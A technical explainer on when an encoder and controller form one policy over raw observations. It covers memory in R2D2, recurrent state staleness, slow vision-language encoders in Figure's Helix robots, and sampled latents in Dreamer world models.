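# When an encoder and a controller do not amount to one policy on raw observations: memory, learning in use and active perception

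## The claim that an encoder plus a controller is one policy

In robotics and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Many agents have two parts. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent, a much shorter vector of numbers, and a controller chooses an action from the latent alone. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It is natural to treat the encoder and controller together as one policy that takes in observations and outputs actions, with the latent as an internal detail. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) write their agents this way in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, as a controller applied to the output of an encoder.

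The claim matters in practice because it determines whether an engineer can test a whole agent by feeding it images one at a time and recording the actions. If the claim is false for an agent, that test can miss most of what the agent will do.

Both situations occur in Put Back Block, a task that Pala, Majumder and colleagues (2026) used to test two-armed robots in *MemBodied*. A block lies on one of four pads, and the robot has to move it to the centre of the table, press a button, and then return it to the pad where it started. The encoder compresses the observation, which is what the cameras and joint sensors deliver at one time step, and the controller turns the result into arm movements. The robot can see where to pick the block up, but when it has to return the block, the current observation no longer shows which pad it started on.

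### The simple case

Write $E$ for the encoder, $C$ for the controller and $o$ for the current observation. Suppose that $E$ is fixed, so that its parameters do not change, and memoryless, so that its output depends on $o$ and nothing else. Suppose the same of $C$. For each observation, $E$ gives exactly one latent, $E(o)$. For each latent, $C$ gives exactly one action, or one probability distribution over actions if the controller randomises. The rule

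$$\pi(o) = C(E(o))$$

therefore gives one action, or one distribution, for each observation. That is the definition of a raw-observation policy, so the composition of $E$ and $C$ is one. The size of the latent, the type of network and the method of training play no part in the proof.

Whether an encoder plus a controller is one policy depends partly on what counts as an observation. The agents of Ricciardi and colleagues drive a simulated car, and each input is a stack of four consecutive images, because a single image does not show speed. The encoder and controller together form a policy on four-image stacks but not on single images, since the same final image can require different actions depending on the three images before it.

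A similar error can occur at the output. Many robot controllers produce a chunk of movements from one observation. In the simulated tasks of Pala and colleagues, each chunk contains 50 movements, so by the thirtieth the robot is acting on an image about thirty steps old. The system in *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) shortens the delay by executing only the first part of each chunk before taking a new observation. In both designs, the simple claim holds at best for each call to the controller, not for each time step.

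### The converse, with four observations

Every fixed, memoryless pair of encoder and controller is a policy on raw observations, but the choice of encoder can rule out some of those policies. For example, a gripper with only two actions might have to go down to a block and lift it, using an encoder that gives the same latent for two of the four observations. The controller must then respond to those two observations in the same way, which rules out any policy that treats them differently.

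| Observation | Latent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| $o_1$: gripper well above the block | $u$ | down |
| $o_2$: gripper almost at the block, block on the table | $v$ | down |
| $o_3$: gripper holding the block just off the table | $v$ | up |
| $o_4$: gripper holding the block high above the table | $w$ | up |

A policy on the raw observations can follow the last column, but a controller on this latent cannot, because the encoder maps both $o_2$ and $o_3$ to $v$ and the controller must behave the same way at both. With two actions, there are 16 deterministic policies on four observations and only 8 on three latents, so the encoder rules out half of them before anyone trains a controller.

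A raw-observation policy $\pi$ can be rebuilt on the latent if and only if $\pi(o) = \pi(o')$ whenever $E(o) = E(o')$. The example shows why this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient. For each latent $z$ that the encoder can output, pick any observation with $E(o) = z$ and set $C(z) = \pi(o)$. The condition guarantees that every choice of observation gives the same $C(z)$. An encoder can therefore usually merge two tablecloth colours without harm, but if it merges $o_2$ and $o_3$, the controller can no longer do the task.

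Something close to this happens with real encoders. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 14 existing image encoders, trained on large image or video collections, for robot control without training them further. In a pick-up demonstration, the frames in which the gripper descends and those in which it rises had nearly the same features, since only the few pixels around the block had changed. The features still differed slightly, so a perfect controller could tell the frames apart. But it is hard for a controller trained on 25 demonstrations per task to learn to give opposite outputs for almost identical inputs.

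Tsagkas and colleagues added the number of the current time step to the controller's input, which raised success by 16.4% on a bin-picking task where it had been below 50%. With this addition, the encoder and controller no longer form a raw-observation policy, because the step number acts as a very small memory and the same image can lead to one action at step 20 and another at step 90.

### What the current observation leaves out

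Merging is a fault of the encoder, but in Put Back Block the problem is in the observation itself. Once the block is at the centre and the button is down, the scene looks the same whichever pad the block came from. This is called partial observability, which means that the observation does not determine the state of the world. The standard model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world has a hidden state, each action changes that state according to fixed probabilities, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state.

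When the robot chooses a pad, a raw-observation policy receives the same observation in all four cases, so it must use the same probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ for the four pads in each case. If each pad is equally likely to be the right one, the chance of success is $(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4)/4$, which is at most one quarter. Neither more training nor a better encoder of the current image can raise this limit.

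The measured figures are close to that limit. In 50 simulated runs, Pala and colleagues found that a policy without memory moved the block and pressed the button every time, then went to the wrong pad in 37 runs. Its 13 correct choices were about what its habitual preference among the pads would produce by chance. The same base model with a memory went to the wrong pad in 13 runs. Complete success rose less than that suggests, from 6% to 40%, largely because the arm often reached the right pad and then failed to let go of the block. The count of wrong pads is therefore better evidence about memory than the success rate.

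*MemoryVAM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker contrast on physical robots. With memory, success rose from 0% to 80% at returning an object to its first position, and from 5% to 75% at following a toy hidden under one of several cups as the cups change places. Recall may not explain all of that gap. The version without memory also scored 0% at picking up a toy just once, which requires no counting, and the version with memory has a component that uses the memory to decide when the task is complete.

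Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, calculate exactly how much a policy can lose by using only the current observation in a small artificial problem. The agent moves along a row of cells and sees only the colour of its cell, which is one of two. In each cell, one action earns +1 and moves the agent forward, while the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The colour alone does not determine which action is right. An agent that counts its steps knows where it is and always earns +1, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The best fixed deterministic rule from colours to actions earns $(1+\gamma-\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^3)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the rule earns about 4.0 and the agent that counts earns 10. A clock would be enough to solve this problem, but not Put Back Block, where the time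 is the same whichever pad the block came from.

### Unrolling an encoder that has memory

The usual remedy is an encoder that carries a recurrent state from one step to the next. Let $a_{t-1}$ be the previous action and let the latent itself serve as the memory:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad z_1 = f_0(o_1).$$

The function $f_0$ sets the first latent and $f$ makes every later one. The controller still sees only $z_t$. To find out what the composition is, Sinha and Mahajan substitute each latent into the next:

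$$z_2 = f(f_0(o_1), a_1, o_2)$$

$$z_3 = f(f(f_0(o_1), a_1, o_2), a_2, o_3)$$

After the substitution no latent remains on the right-hand side. There are only observations and actions. The same step works at every later time. If $z_{t-1}$ is a function of everything up to time $t-1$, then $z_t$ is a function of that together with $a_{t-1}$ and $o_t$. Call the whole record the history,

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

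and write $\sigma_t$ for the function that results from the substitution, so that $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$. The agent's action is then $C(\sigma_t(h_t))$. This is a history policy, which *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) defines as a map from histories to distributions over actions.

A very simple $f$ is enough for Put Back Block. Let $f_0$ store the number of the pad the block is on, and let $f$ copy that number forward while it updates a description of the current scene. At the moment of choice, four possible histories end in the same image but produce four different latents, so the controller can send the arm to a different place for each history, which no raw-observation policy can do.

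The condition from the four-observation example also shows when memory makes no difference, if we treat "keep only the last observation" as an encoder of histories. A history policy can be rewritten as a raw-observation policy if and only if it acts alike on all histories that end in the same observation. A policy with a recurrent encoder can meet this condition, for example if the controller ignores the stored pad number, but its construction does not guarantee this. Similar scores do not guarantee it either. On the standard LIBERO robot tasks, where the current view is enough, the memory model of Pala and colleagues averaged 95.1% and a published model without memory averaged 94.2%, but two systems can succeed about equally often and still act differently on the same image.

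Some of the disagreement over the original claim comes from different definitions of "policy". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a map from the history to a distribution over actions, and describes a recurrent encoder as a way to encode that history recursively. Under this definition, an encoder with memory plus a controller is still a policy. Ricciardi and colleagues define a policy as a map from observations to actions, which excludes that combination. An argument that switches between these definitions will seem to prove that memory changes nothing.

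The review *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes encoders that take the full history, the last few observations, or only the current one. An encoder of the full history need not be recurrent. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, note that in Transformers, the networks behind most language models, the new latent cannot in general be computed from just the old latent, the last action and the new observation. The memory of Jiang and colleagues is not recurrent either, since it stores features of past frames and compresses the whole collection afresh each time. The result is still a history policy, but the storage and computation it needs grow with the length of the run. The memory of Pala and colleagues has a fixed size. It sits inside the layers that generate the actions rather than in front of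 them, but this does not change the composition as a whole.

The unrolling requires $f$ to stay the same and $z_1$ to depend only on the first observation. If the parameters of $f$ change during use, they become a further memory. Pala and colleagues normally meet the second condition by resetting the memory at the start of each run. When they let the recurrent part carry over from the previous run, average success over five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The same observations and actions within a run could then lead to different behaviour, depending on what had happened before the run began. Such an agent is a history policy only if the history extends back to the last reset.

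### Four meanings of "equivalent"

The claim that an encoder and a controller are "equivalent to one policy" can mean any of four things, and it can be true of an agent in some of these senses but not in others.

The narrowest version of the claim is that the composition and some raw-observation policy are **equal on the current observation**, meaning that for every observation, both give the same distribution over actions, whatever came before. This property makes image-by-image testing valid. An encoder with memory can break it, because two histories that end in the same image can give different latents.

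Two systems are **equal on the history** if they give the same distribution over actions after every possible history. A fixed recurrent encoder with a fixed starting rule meets this condition, by the unrolling above. An encoder that samples its latent at random, or that keeps learning while in use, may not, because the history no longer determines the latent. Sampling is common. In the general scheme for world models (learned models that predict how the agent's surroundings will change) in Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the encoder outputs a distribution and the latent is drawn from it. Equality can then hold only for action probabilities averaged over the possible draws. *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022) uses this averaging.

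A third meaning applies when the agent's actions affect its later observations. Two systems are **equal in the closed loop** if they produce the same distribution over complete runs when placed in the same environment. Exact equality on the history guarantees this. Both systems start from the same distribution of first observations. At each step, given the same history, they choose actions with the same probabilities and the environment responds with the same probabilities, so the distribution over histories remains the same for both systems until the run ends. But systems that are equal in the closed loop may still differ on histories that neither ever produces. For example, if a robot always presses the button before it returns the block, its runs don't depend on its rule for histories in which it returned the block without pressing the button.

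When two policies are only approximately equal, a close match on recorded data is weak evidence that they will match in the closed loop. Zhu points out that a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour learns from the histories in the recordings but then has to act on histories that its own actions produce. A small error leads to an unfamiliar observation, where a larger error is more likely. Even without that effect, a copy that errs independently in 1% of steps completes a 100-step run without an error only about 37% of the time. The risk of a mismatch in the closed loop is a particular concern for an encoder that reads the controller's past actions, because in use those actions come from a different source than the actions in the recordings.

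The last meaning concerns the parts rather than the whole. The encoder and the controller are **replaceable** if engineers can design, train or exchange each without the other. Composing them into one policy does not guarantee this. If $T$ is any invertible transformation of the latent, the encoder $T(E(o))$ with the controller $C(T^{-1}(z))$ gives the same action for every observation as the original pair. But the new encoder with the old controller gives $C(T(E(o)))$, which may be nonsense. Two agents can thus be identical as policies even though their parts cannot be swapped. Training the encoder on the controller's learning signal threatens replaceability, because the two parts settle on a code that other encoders and controllers were not trained to use. Ni and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems sometimes train a shared encoder this way, along with the policy.

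Ricciardi and colleagues measured the effect by joining encoders and controllers from separately trained driving agents. Even when both agents had trained on the same task with the same green background, the direct combination scored 175 on average, with wide variation. The researchers then used pairs of matching observations to estimate a transformation between the two latent spaces, an approximate $T$, and placed it between encoder and controller. The score rose to 822 without retraining. The same repair was much less effective in a simulated moon-landing task, where it raised the combined agents' score from −413 to 19, while agents trained as a whole scored 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is so sensitive that a slight mismatch in the latent can cause a crash.

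## Encoders with memory: the game-playing agent R2D2

The unrolling argument shows that a fixed recurrent encoder and a controller form a history policy, but it doesn't show how much such an agent depends on its history. R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), an agent that learns to play video games from the screen image, is a useful historical case because its designers measured that dependence. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced it in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019). R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on Atari-57, a set of 57 Atari console games, and was the first agent to exceed human-level performance on 52 of them.

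### How R2D2 works

R2D2 computes a Q-value for each available action, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action, except when it explores at random.

Each image passes through a convolutional network, and the result goes into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. The LSTM also receives the previous action and reward, which we can count as part of the observation. The last layers turn the LSTM's output into Q-values. The convolutional network and the LSTM are therefore the encoder, the LSTM's output is the latent, and the last layers are the controller.

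During training, normally 256 copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time. They send their experience to a replay buffer, a large store from which a single learner draws examples to improve the network. R2D2 stores sequences of 80 steps because an LSTM has to learn from consecutive steps, whereas an agent without memory can learn from single steps in any order.

### Taking the memory away from a trained agent

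Kapturowski and colleagues tested how much the trained agent relied on its memory by letting the policy see only the last $k$ steps and reducing $k$ to 0, which left only the current observation. At each $k$ they recorded the score, how often the greedy action matched the one the same network chose with its full history, and how much the Q-values had changed.

They used two very different tasks. One was Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The screen shows the whole maze, so the game is almost fully observable. The other was a water maze from DMLab, a set of first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The agent has to find an invisible platform, is then moved to a random position and has to find the platform again (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022, *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*). The view from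 any spot is the same wherever the platform is.

In both tasks, the score fell gradually as $k$ fell. The greedy actions also matched the unrestricted agent's less often, and the Q-values differed more from that agent's.

Any action that changes when the past is cut off shows that R2D2 is not a raw-observation policy, because the current observation stays the same. The drop in agreement shows that such changes occur even in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player can see almost everything.

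The fall in score is harder to interpret. A history never begins in the middle of a game in normal play, so the restricted network has to work with recurrent states that may have been rare in training. It may play badly because those states are unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks useful information from the missing steps. This is more of a concern in Ms. Pac-Man than in the water maze, where the agent clearly needs to remember where it found the platform. Testing an agent trained without memory from the start would settle the question for Ms. Pac-Man.

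### Training an agent without memory

Kapturowski and colleagues also trained a feed-forward version of R2D2, with no recurrent state. They compared the two on human-normalised scores, which put a random player at 0% and a human at 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The median score over the Atari games was 589.2% of the human score without the LSTM and 1920.6% with it. Most of these games do not require memory for good play, although memory helps a strong agent play better.

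Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, added an LSTM to Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), a strong Atari agent that otherwise sees only the last four images. The score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 10,081 to 12,923, or from about 147% to 190% of the human level. The median over all games rose from 420% to 613%, but the score in Seaquest, a submarine game, fell from 428,263 to 256,634.

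Clark and colleagues also watched how the two agents played. In NameThisGame, a diver periodically receives oxygen from a fisherman. The agent without the LSTM often missed the oxygen, apparently because it could not tell how long ago the last delivery was. The agent with the LSTM left after each delivery and came back before the next. In a first-person task where the player collects health packs, the agent without the LSTM sometimes got stuck turning between two views, neither of which contained a pack. We would expect this of a rule that depends only on recent images, because the first view leads to a turn towards the second, and the second leads to a turn back.

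But an LSTM may raise the score even when the current observation is enough for a good policy. In Venture, where one reward can take hundreds of steps, the agent without the LSTM sometimes reached a reward by chance but never learned to repeat it. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. A recurrent network may make this easier to learn. The gap between 589.2% and 1920.6% probably reflects both missing information and easier credit assignment, so we cannot use it to measure how much information the screen leaves out.

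In one version of Mortar Mayhem, a task built by Pleines and colleagues, the agent sees a list of ten movement commands at every step and has to carry them out in order, with a reward of 0.1 for each. However, nothing on the screen shows how many commands the agent has already completed. Without a recurrent layer, no training run scored above 0.1 on new command lists, the reward for a single command.

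### How a recurrent state goes stale

Memory also complicates training. A stored sequence usually starts in the middle of a game, so the learner needs an initial recurrent state. It could get one by replaying the game from the beginning, but this takes too much computation when games are long.

The simplest method is to start the recurrent state from zeros, as if the game had just begun. Another is to store the actor's recurrent state with the sequence and start from that. But the learner keeps changing the network, so by the time it uses the sequence, the stored state is stale, meaning that it comes from older parameters and the current network might have produced a different one. A third method, burn-in, runs the current network over some steps before the training part of the sequence, solely to build up a recurrent state. Kapturowski and colleagues tried burn-in periods of 20 and 40 steps,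 and combined burn-in with both zero and stored starting states.

A memory that holds one number shows why the methods differ. Let the update be

$$z_t = w z_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, and suppose that the input is always 1. After many steps, $z$ settles at $1/(1-w)$. If the actor had $w = 0.90$, it stored 10. If the learner has since changed $w$ to 0.91, the right value is about 11.1. The stored state is wrong by 1.1 and the zero start by 11.1. Each step of burn-in multiplies either error by 0.91, so after 40 steps about 2% of it remains. The best result comes from using a stored state and burn-in together.

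The same example shows a limit of burn-in. If $w = 1$, neither the memory nor the error fades. An agent that saw an important cue 200 steps ago cannot recover it by rerunning the last 40 steps. The cue remains only in the stored state, which the current network may read slightly wrongly.

To measure the effect on a real network, Kapturowski and colleagues defined a Q-value discrepancy. Let $h_{t+i}$ be the recurrent state that the actor stored at step $t+i$. Let $\hat h_{t+i}$ be the state that the learner reaches at the same step, after starting with one of the methods above and running the network with its current parameters $\hat\theta$. Let $q(h; \hat\theta)$ be the list of Q-values, one per action, that the current network computes from state $h$. Then

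$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(\hat h_{t+i}; \hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i}; \hat\theta) \rVert_2}{\left| \max_{a,j} \, q(\hat h_{t+j}; \hat\theta)_a \right|}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the two lists. Both are computed with the current parameters, so they differ only because of the recurrent state. The denominator is the largest Q-value over all actions $a$ and steps $j$ in the sequence, which makes discrepancies comparable between games with large and small rewards. If the two lists are (10, 8) and (9, 8), and 10 is the largest value in the sequence, the discrepancy is 0.1.

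The researchers computed $\Delta Q$ at the first and last steps of the training part on several DMLab tasks. The zero start gave by far the largest discrepancies. These shrank towards the end of the sequence, as the network recovered from its artificial start, but stayed larger than with stored states. Adding burn-in to a zero start reduced the discrepancy at the beginning of the sequence but made little difference at the end. Stored states helped more, and combining them with burn-in gave the smallest discrepancy at the last step and the most reliable gains in score. R2D2 uses this combination, with a burn-in of 40 steps.

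The measure is flawed because it compares the learner's state with the actor's stored state, which is itself stale, rather than with the state the current network would have reached from the start of the game. With a stored state and no burn-in, the discrepancy at the first step is always zero, because the learner starts from the state it is compared with. The discrepancy at the last step is a fairer test, and the improvement in scores is better evidence than either.

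The choice of starting method also affected how much the finished agents relied on memory. When Kapturowski and colleagues ran the memory-restriction experiment on agents trained with each method, the agents trained from stored states lost performance much faster as $k$ fell than those trained from zeros. This suggests that the agents trained from stored states had learned to use more of their history. With full memory, the two methods produced similar scores in Ms. Pac-Man, but the agent trained from stored states did better in the water maze. Two agents with the same architecture can therefore both be history policies while one behaves much more like a raw-observation policy than the other.

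How stale the states are depends partly on the hardware. When the researchers cut the number of actors from 256 to 64, the parameter lag rose from about 1,500 to 5,500 updates. Parameter lag is the number of updates between the parameters that generated a sequence and the learner's current parameters. With fewer actors, new experience arrives more slowly and old sequences stay in the buffer longer, while the learner continues at its usual speed. Changing only the number of machines can therefore change how well the agent learns to remember.

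This kind of staleness ends when training ends, because once the parameters are fixed, the encoder and controller together amount to one policy on the observation history. If the encoder keeps learning after deployment, the problem returns.

### What newer methods do about staleness

Clark and colleagues avoid much of the problem by not training the part of the encoder that feeds the memory. Their method, RISE, has two image encoders. One is an existing image classifier that stays fixed. It processes each image once, and the buffer stores the result, which never becomes outdated because the classifier never changes. The other is a convolutional network that learns in the usual way but processes only the current observation, which for BTR is the stack of four images. The Q-values are

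$$Q = \omega\big(\Omega(\psi(\bar\varphi(o_{t-k}), \ldots, \bar\varphi(o_t))) \cdot \varphi(o_t)\big),$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is the fixed encoder, $\psi$ the LSTM, $\varphi$ the trained encoder and $\omega$ the controller. $\Omega$ resizes the LSTM's output so that it can multiply the output of $\varphi$. The LSTM still changes during training, but the learner can afford to rerun it over the last 160 steps each time because the expensive image processing is already done.

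With R2D2's original settings, one training batch needs 15,360 passes through the convolutional network, compared with 512 for RISE. This overstates the saving somewhat, because R2D2's batch updates 5,120 Q-values and RISE's only 256, so R2D2 needs three passes per value and RISE needs two. The larger advantage is that RISE can learn from small batches of unrelated steps, whereas the steps in an R2D2 sequence closely resemble each other. RISE scored 22.9% higher than an ordinary LSTM added to BTR and took 84% less time. But the ordinary LSTM used a history of only 20 steps, because a run with 160 would have taken more than 300 hours, so part of the difference in score may come from RISE's longer memory.

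As the formula defines it, this agent is a policy on a window of about 160 past observations. If we call the whole window one observation, the simple claim still holds, as it does for the driving agents with their four-image stacks. The agent cannot use anything that happened before the window.

Clark and colleagues also tested the effect of stale encodings by replacing the fixed classifier with the agent's own encoder, which kept changing after it had produced the stored encodings. Performance fell only slightly. Using a slowly changing average of that encoder should have reduced the staleness, but it made the results worse. Adding R2D2's stored states and extra burn-in to RISE had little effect, perhaps because a 160-step window already works as a long burn-in.

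Other attempts to refresh old states have brought similarly small gains. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that still store recurrent states in the replay buffer, and reports that adjusting each stored state with gradients to reduce the training error made little difference compared with leaving it stale. Pleines and colleagues recomputed the recurrent states during training with PPO, which learns only from recent experience and then discards it, and saw no notable improvement.

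These results are consistent with those of R2D2. In the PPO experiments, the learner made at most 32 updates on each batch of experience, compared with R2D2's lag of 1,500 updates or more, so the states had little time to go stale. The tests of RISE used five Atari games, while R2D2's clearest benefit from stored states came in a maze that cannot be solved without memory. Staleness probably does little harm when the lag is short, the window is long or the task needs little memory. None of these experiments shows that staleness is harmless for an agent that must remember one cue for thousands of steps.

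A different approach is to train the recurrent state directly to contain what the agent needs. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, start from the idea of an information state, a summary of the history that suffices to predict the reward and its own next value. A real recurrent state does this only approximately. Suppose that its reward predictions are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and its predictions of its own next value by at most $\delta$, under a suitable measure of distance between distributions. The policy that is best according to this approximate model then loses at most

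$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \gamma \delta \rho\right)$$

in total discounted reward compared with the best history policy. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\rho$ reflects how strongly the estimated future reward varies with the state. The guarantee is weak in practice. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the value that Clark and colleagues use for BTR with RISE, the factor in front is 667, so even small errors allow a large loss.

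The theory is still useful for guiding training. Seyedsalehi and colleagues added the two prediction errors to the network's training loss, and their agent learned better than R2D2. They also proved that recurrent Q-learning converges in a simplified setting with finitely many states. But the proof assumes that the function updating the recurrent state stays fixed, so the staleness that R2D2 had to deal with cannot arise.

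### Encoders that run more slowly than the controller

A latent can also be stale because it was computed from an older observation, and this happens in use even if the parameters never change. It is common in robots whose encoder is a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, because such a model is too slow to run for every small movement of an arm.

A well-documented example is Helix, which the Californian robot company Figure announced in 2025 for its humanoid robots. According to Figure's *Helix*, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, S2, turns camera images, the robot's state and a spoken or written command into a latent 7 to 9 times a second. A much smaller network, S1, with 80 million parameters, produces 200 actions a second. At 8 latents a second, each latent serves

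$$\frac{200}{8} = 25$$

actions. At the ends of the stated range, the figure is about 22 or 29.

A new latent then arrives every 125 milliseconds, but it describes an older image because S2 needs time to process what it sees. If S2 handles one image at a time and takes the full 125 milliseconds, the image is already 125 milliseconds old when S1 first uses the latent and almost 250 when S1 last uses it. In 250 milliseconds, a hand moving at 40 centimetres a second covers 10 centimetres, which is enough to miss a cup.

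Besides the latent, S1 receives the same kinds of input as S2, camera images and the state of the robot's body, and processes them at a higher rate with its own image network. The latent mainly specifies what to do, for example which object to pick up, while the newer images help S1 guide the hand. The action chunks described earlier cannot be corrected using newer images.

In the terms used here, S1 is therefore more than a controller, because it contains an encoder of its own. Leaving the command aside, the action at time $t$ has the form

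$$a_t = C\big(o_t, E(o_{\tau(t)})\big),$$

where $E$ is S2, $C$ is S1 and $\tau(t)$ is the earlier time at which S2 took its last completed image. Even if neither network has any memory, the whole system is not a raw-observation policy. Two runs can reach the same current image with different older images behind the latent, and so produce different actions. An engineer who tests Helix on single images, giving the same image to both parts, would never see this.

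S1 and S2 together still amount to one policy on the history if the timing is fixed, since the history contains both observations. But S2 runs in the background without waiting for S1. If S2's computing time varies, S1 can receive a newer latent in one run and an older one in another, even when the history is the same. The history then determines the action only if it also records when each latent arrived.

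Figure prepares S1 for the delay by giving the two networks inputs from different times during training, with an offset that matches the delay on the real robot. This should prevent S1 from learning to rely on the latent being current. Figure reports no comparison with a version trained without the offset, or with one in which S1 receives no fresh images, so it is unclear how much the offset helps.

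Figure kept this division in the next version and added a third, faster level, S0 (*Introducing Helix 02*, 2026). S1 still runs 200 times a second and now reads cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the state of the whole body. It sends target joint positions to S0, a new network that keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. S0 therefore takes five steps for each output from S1, receiving fresh measurements of the joints and the body's motion but no images. Figure gives no rate for S2 in this version.

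Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that it completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on human activity. The improvement is evidence that the pretraining data helps, but the comparison does not measure how much a slow encoder hurts performance.

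## Encoders that sample their latent: Dreamer-style world models

In R2D2, the history determines the latent after training. Dreamer agents sample part of the latent at random at every step, so the same history can lead to different latents and different actions. If we substitute each latent into the next, the resulting expression contains these random draws as well as observations and actions. A history policy with the same behaviour still exists, but it has to use the agent's past actions in a way that neither the encoder nor the controller does.

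### An image encoder with a separate memory

A Dreamer agent learns a world model and trains its controller on runs that the model simulates. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an earlier design that is easier to analyze because its image encoder and memory are separate networks. The image encoder, V, compresses each image into a short code, which has 32 numbers in the paper's car-racing task. The memory, M, is a recurrent network that takes the code, the action and its previous state, and predicts a distribution over the next code. The controller is a single linear layer that takes the current code and M's state as input.

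V has no memory, so V and a controller together form a policy on raw observations. Ha and Schmidhuber tested this pair in the racing game, where an average score of 900 counts as solving the task. The pair scored 632, and 788 with a larger controller. When the original small controller could also read M's state, the score rose to 906, and the spread between trials fell from 251 points to 21. Controller size does not explain the gain, since the controller that scored 788 had 1,443 parameters and the one that scored 906 had 867. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to M's state, which contains information about what is likely to happen next.

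We can call either V alone or V and M together the encoder. Either way, the whole agent is a history policy, because M's state depends on earlier images and actions.

### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, joined the two networks more closely in the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer agents inherited. The latent $z_t$ has two parts, a deterministic memory $m_t$ and a random sample $s_t$:

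$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim q(s_t \mid m_t, o_t), \qquad z_t = (m_t, s_t).$$

Before each new image arrives, the recurrent network $f$ computes the new memory from the previous memory, sample and action. The network $q$ then takes the new memory and the image as input and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent draws the sample $s_t$. The controller receives both parts of the latent, the memory and $s_t$.

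Unlike V, $q$ takes the memory as input, so the same image can produce different distributions at different times. The images reach the memory only through the samples. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that no information from an image could bypass the random draw. As a result, a draw early in a run can affect the memory, and so the actions, many steps later.

The model also has a predictor, $p(s_t \mid m_t)$, which estimates the next sample without the image, and training brings its output closer to that of $q$. With the predictor in place of $q$, the agent can simulate runs without new images. Hafner and colleagues' agent, PlaNet, used such runs to plan. Before each action it simulated 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, narrowed the search around the best 100, and repeated this ten times. Dreamer agents replace the search with a trained controller.

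The researchers removed each of the latent's two parts in turn on six simulated movement tasks. Both parts mattered on all six, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. The researchers suggest that the random part helps because the agent cannot see the full starting state, which makes the tasks look partly random to it, and because the noise may lead the planner to choose safer actions.

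Ha and Schmidhuber found that randomness had a related benefit when they trained controllers entirely inside M's simulation of a game in which the player dodges fireballs. A controller trained with almost no randomness in M's predictions survived 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moves at random. It had learned to exploit M's errors, for example by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. A controller trained with much more randomness survived 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

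Both results concern training, so they don't show that a finished agent has to keep sampling. An engineer could replace each draw with the most likely value, and by the unrolling argument, the agent would then be an ordinary history policy.

### The Dreamer line up to 2026

PlaNet drew the random part of its latent as 30 numbers from normal distributions. DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), draws discrete categories instead, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. *ARROW* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and uses 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows about $10^{48}$ different samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the choice between continuous and discrete variables as a design option. The argument below holds for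 both.

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), many models outside the Dreamer line have also adopted the split between memory and sample. But the equations above do not describe every recent agent. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has a new architecture and training objective. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. Dreamer-CDP keeps the general approach but learns its world model without reconstructing images (Zenke Lab, *New paper*, 2026). The agent still samples its latent, though this change affects what the latent learns to contain.

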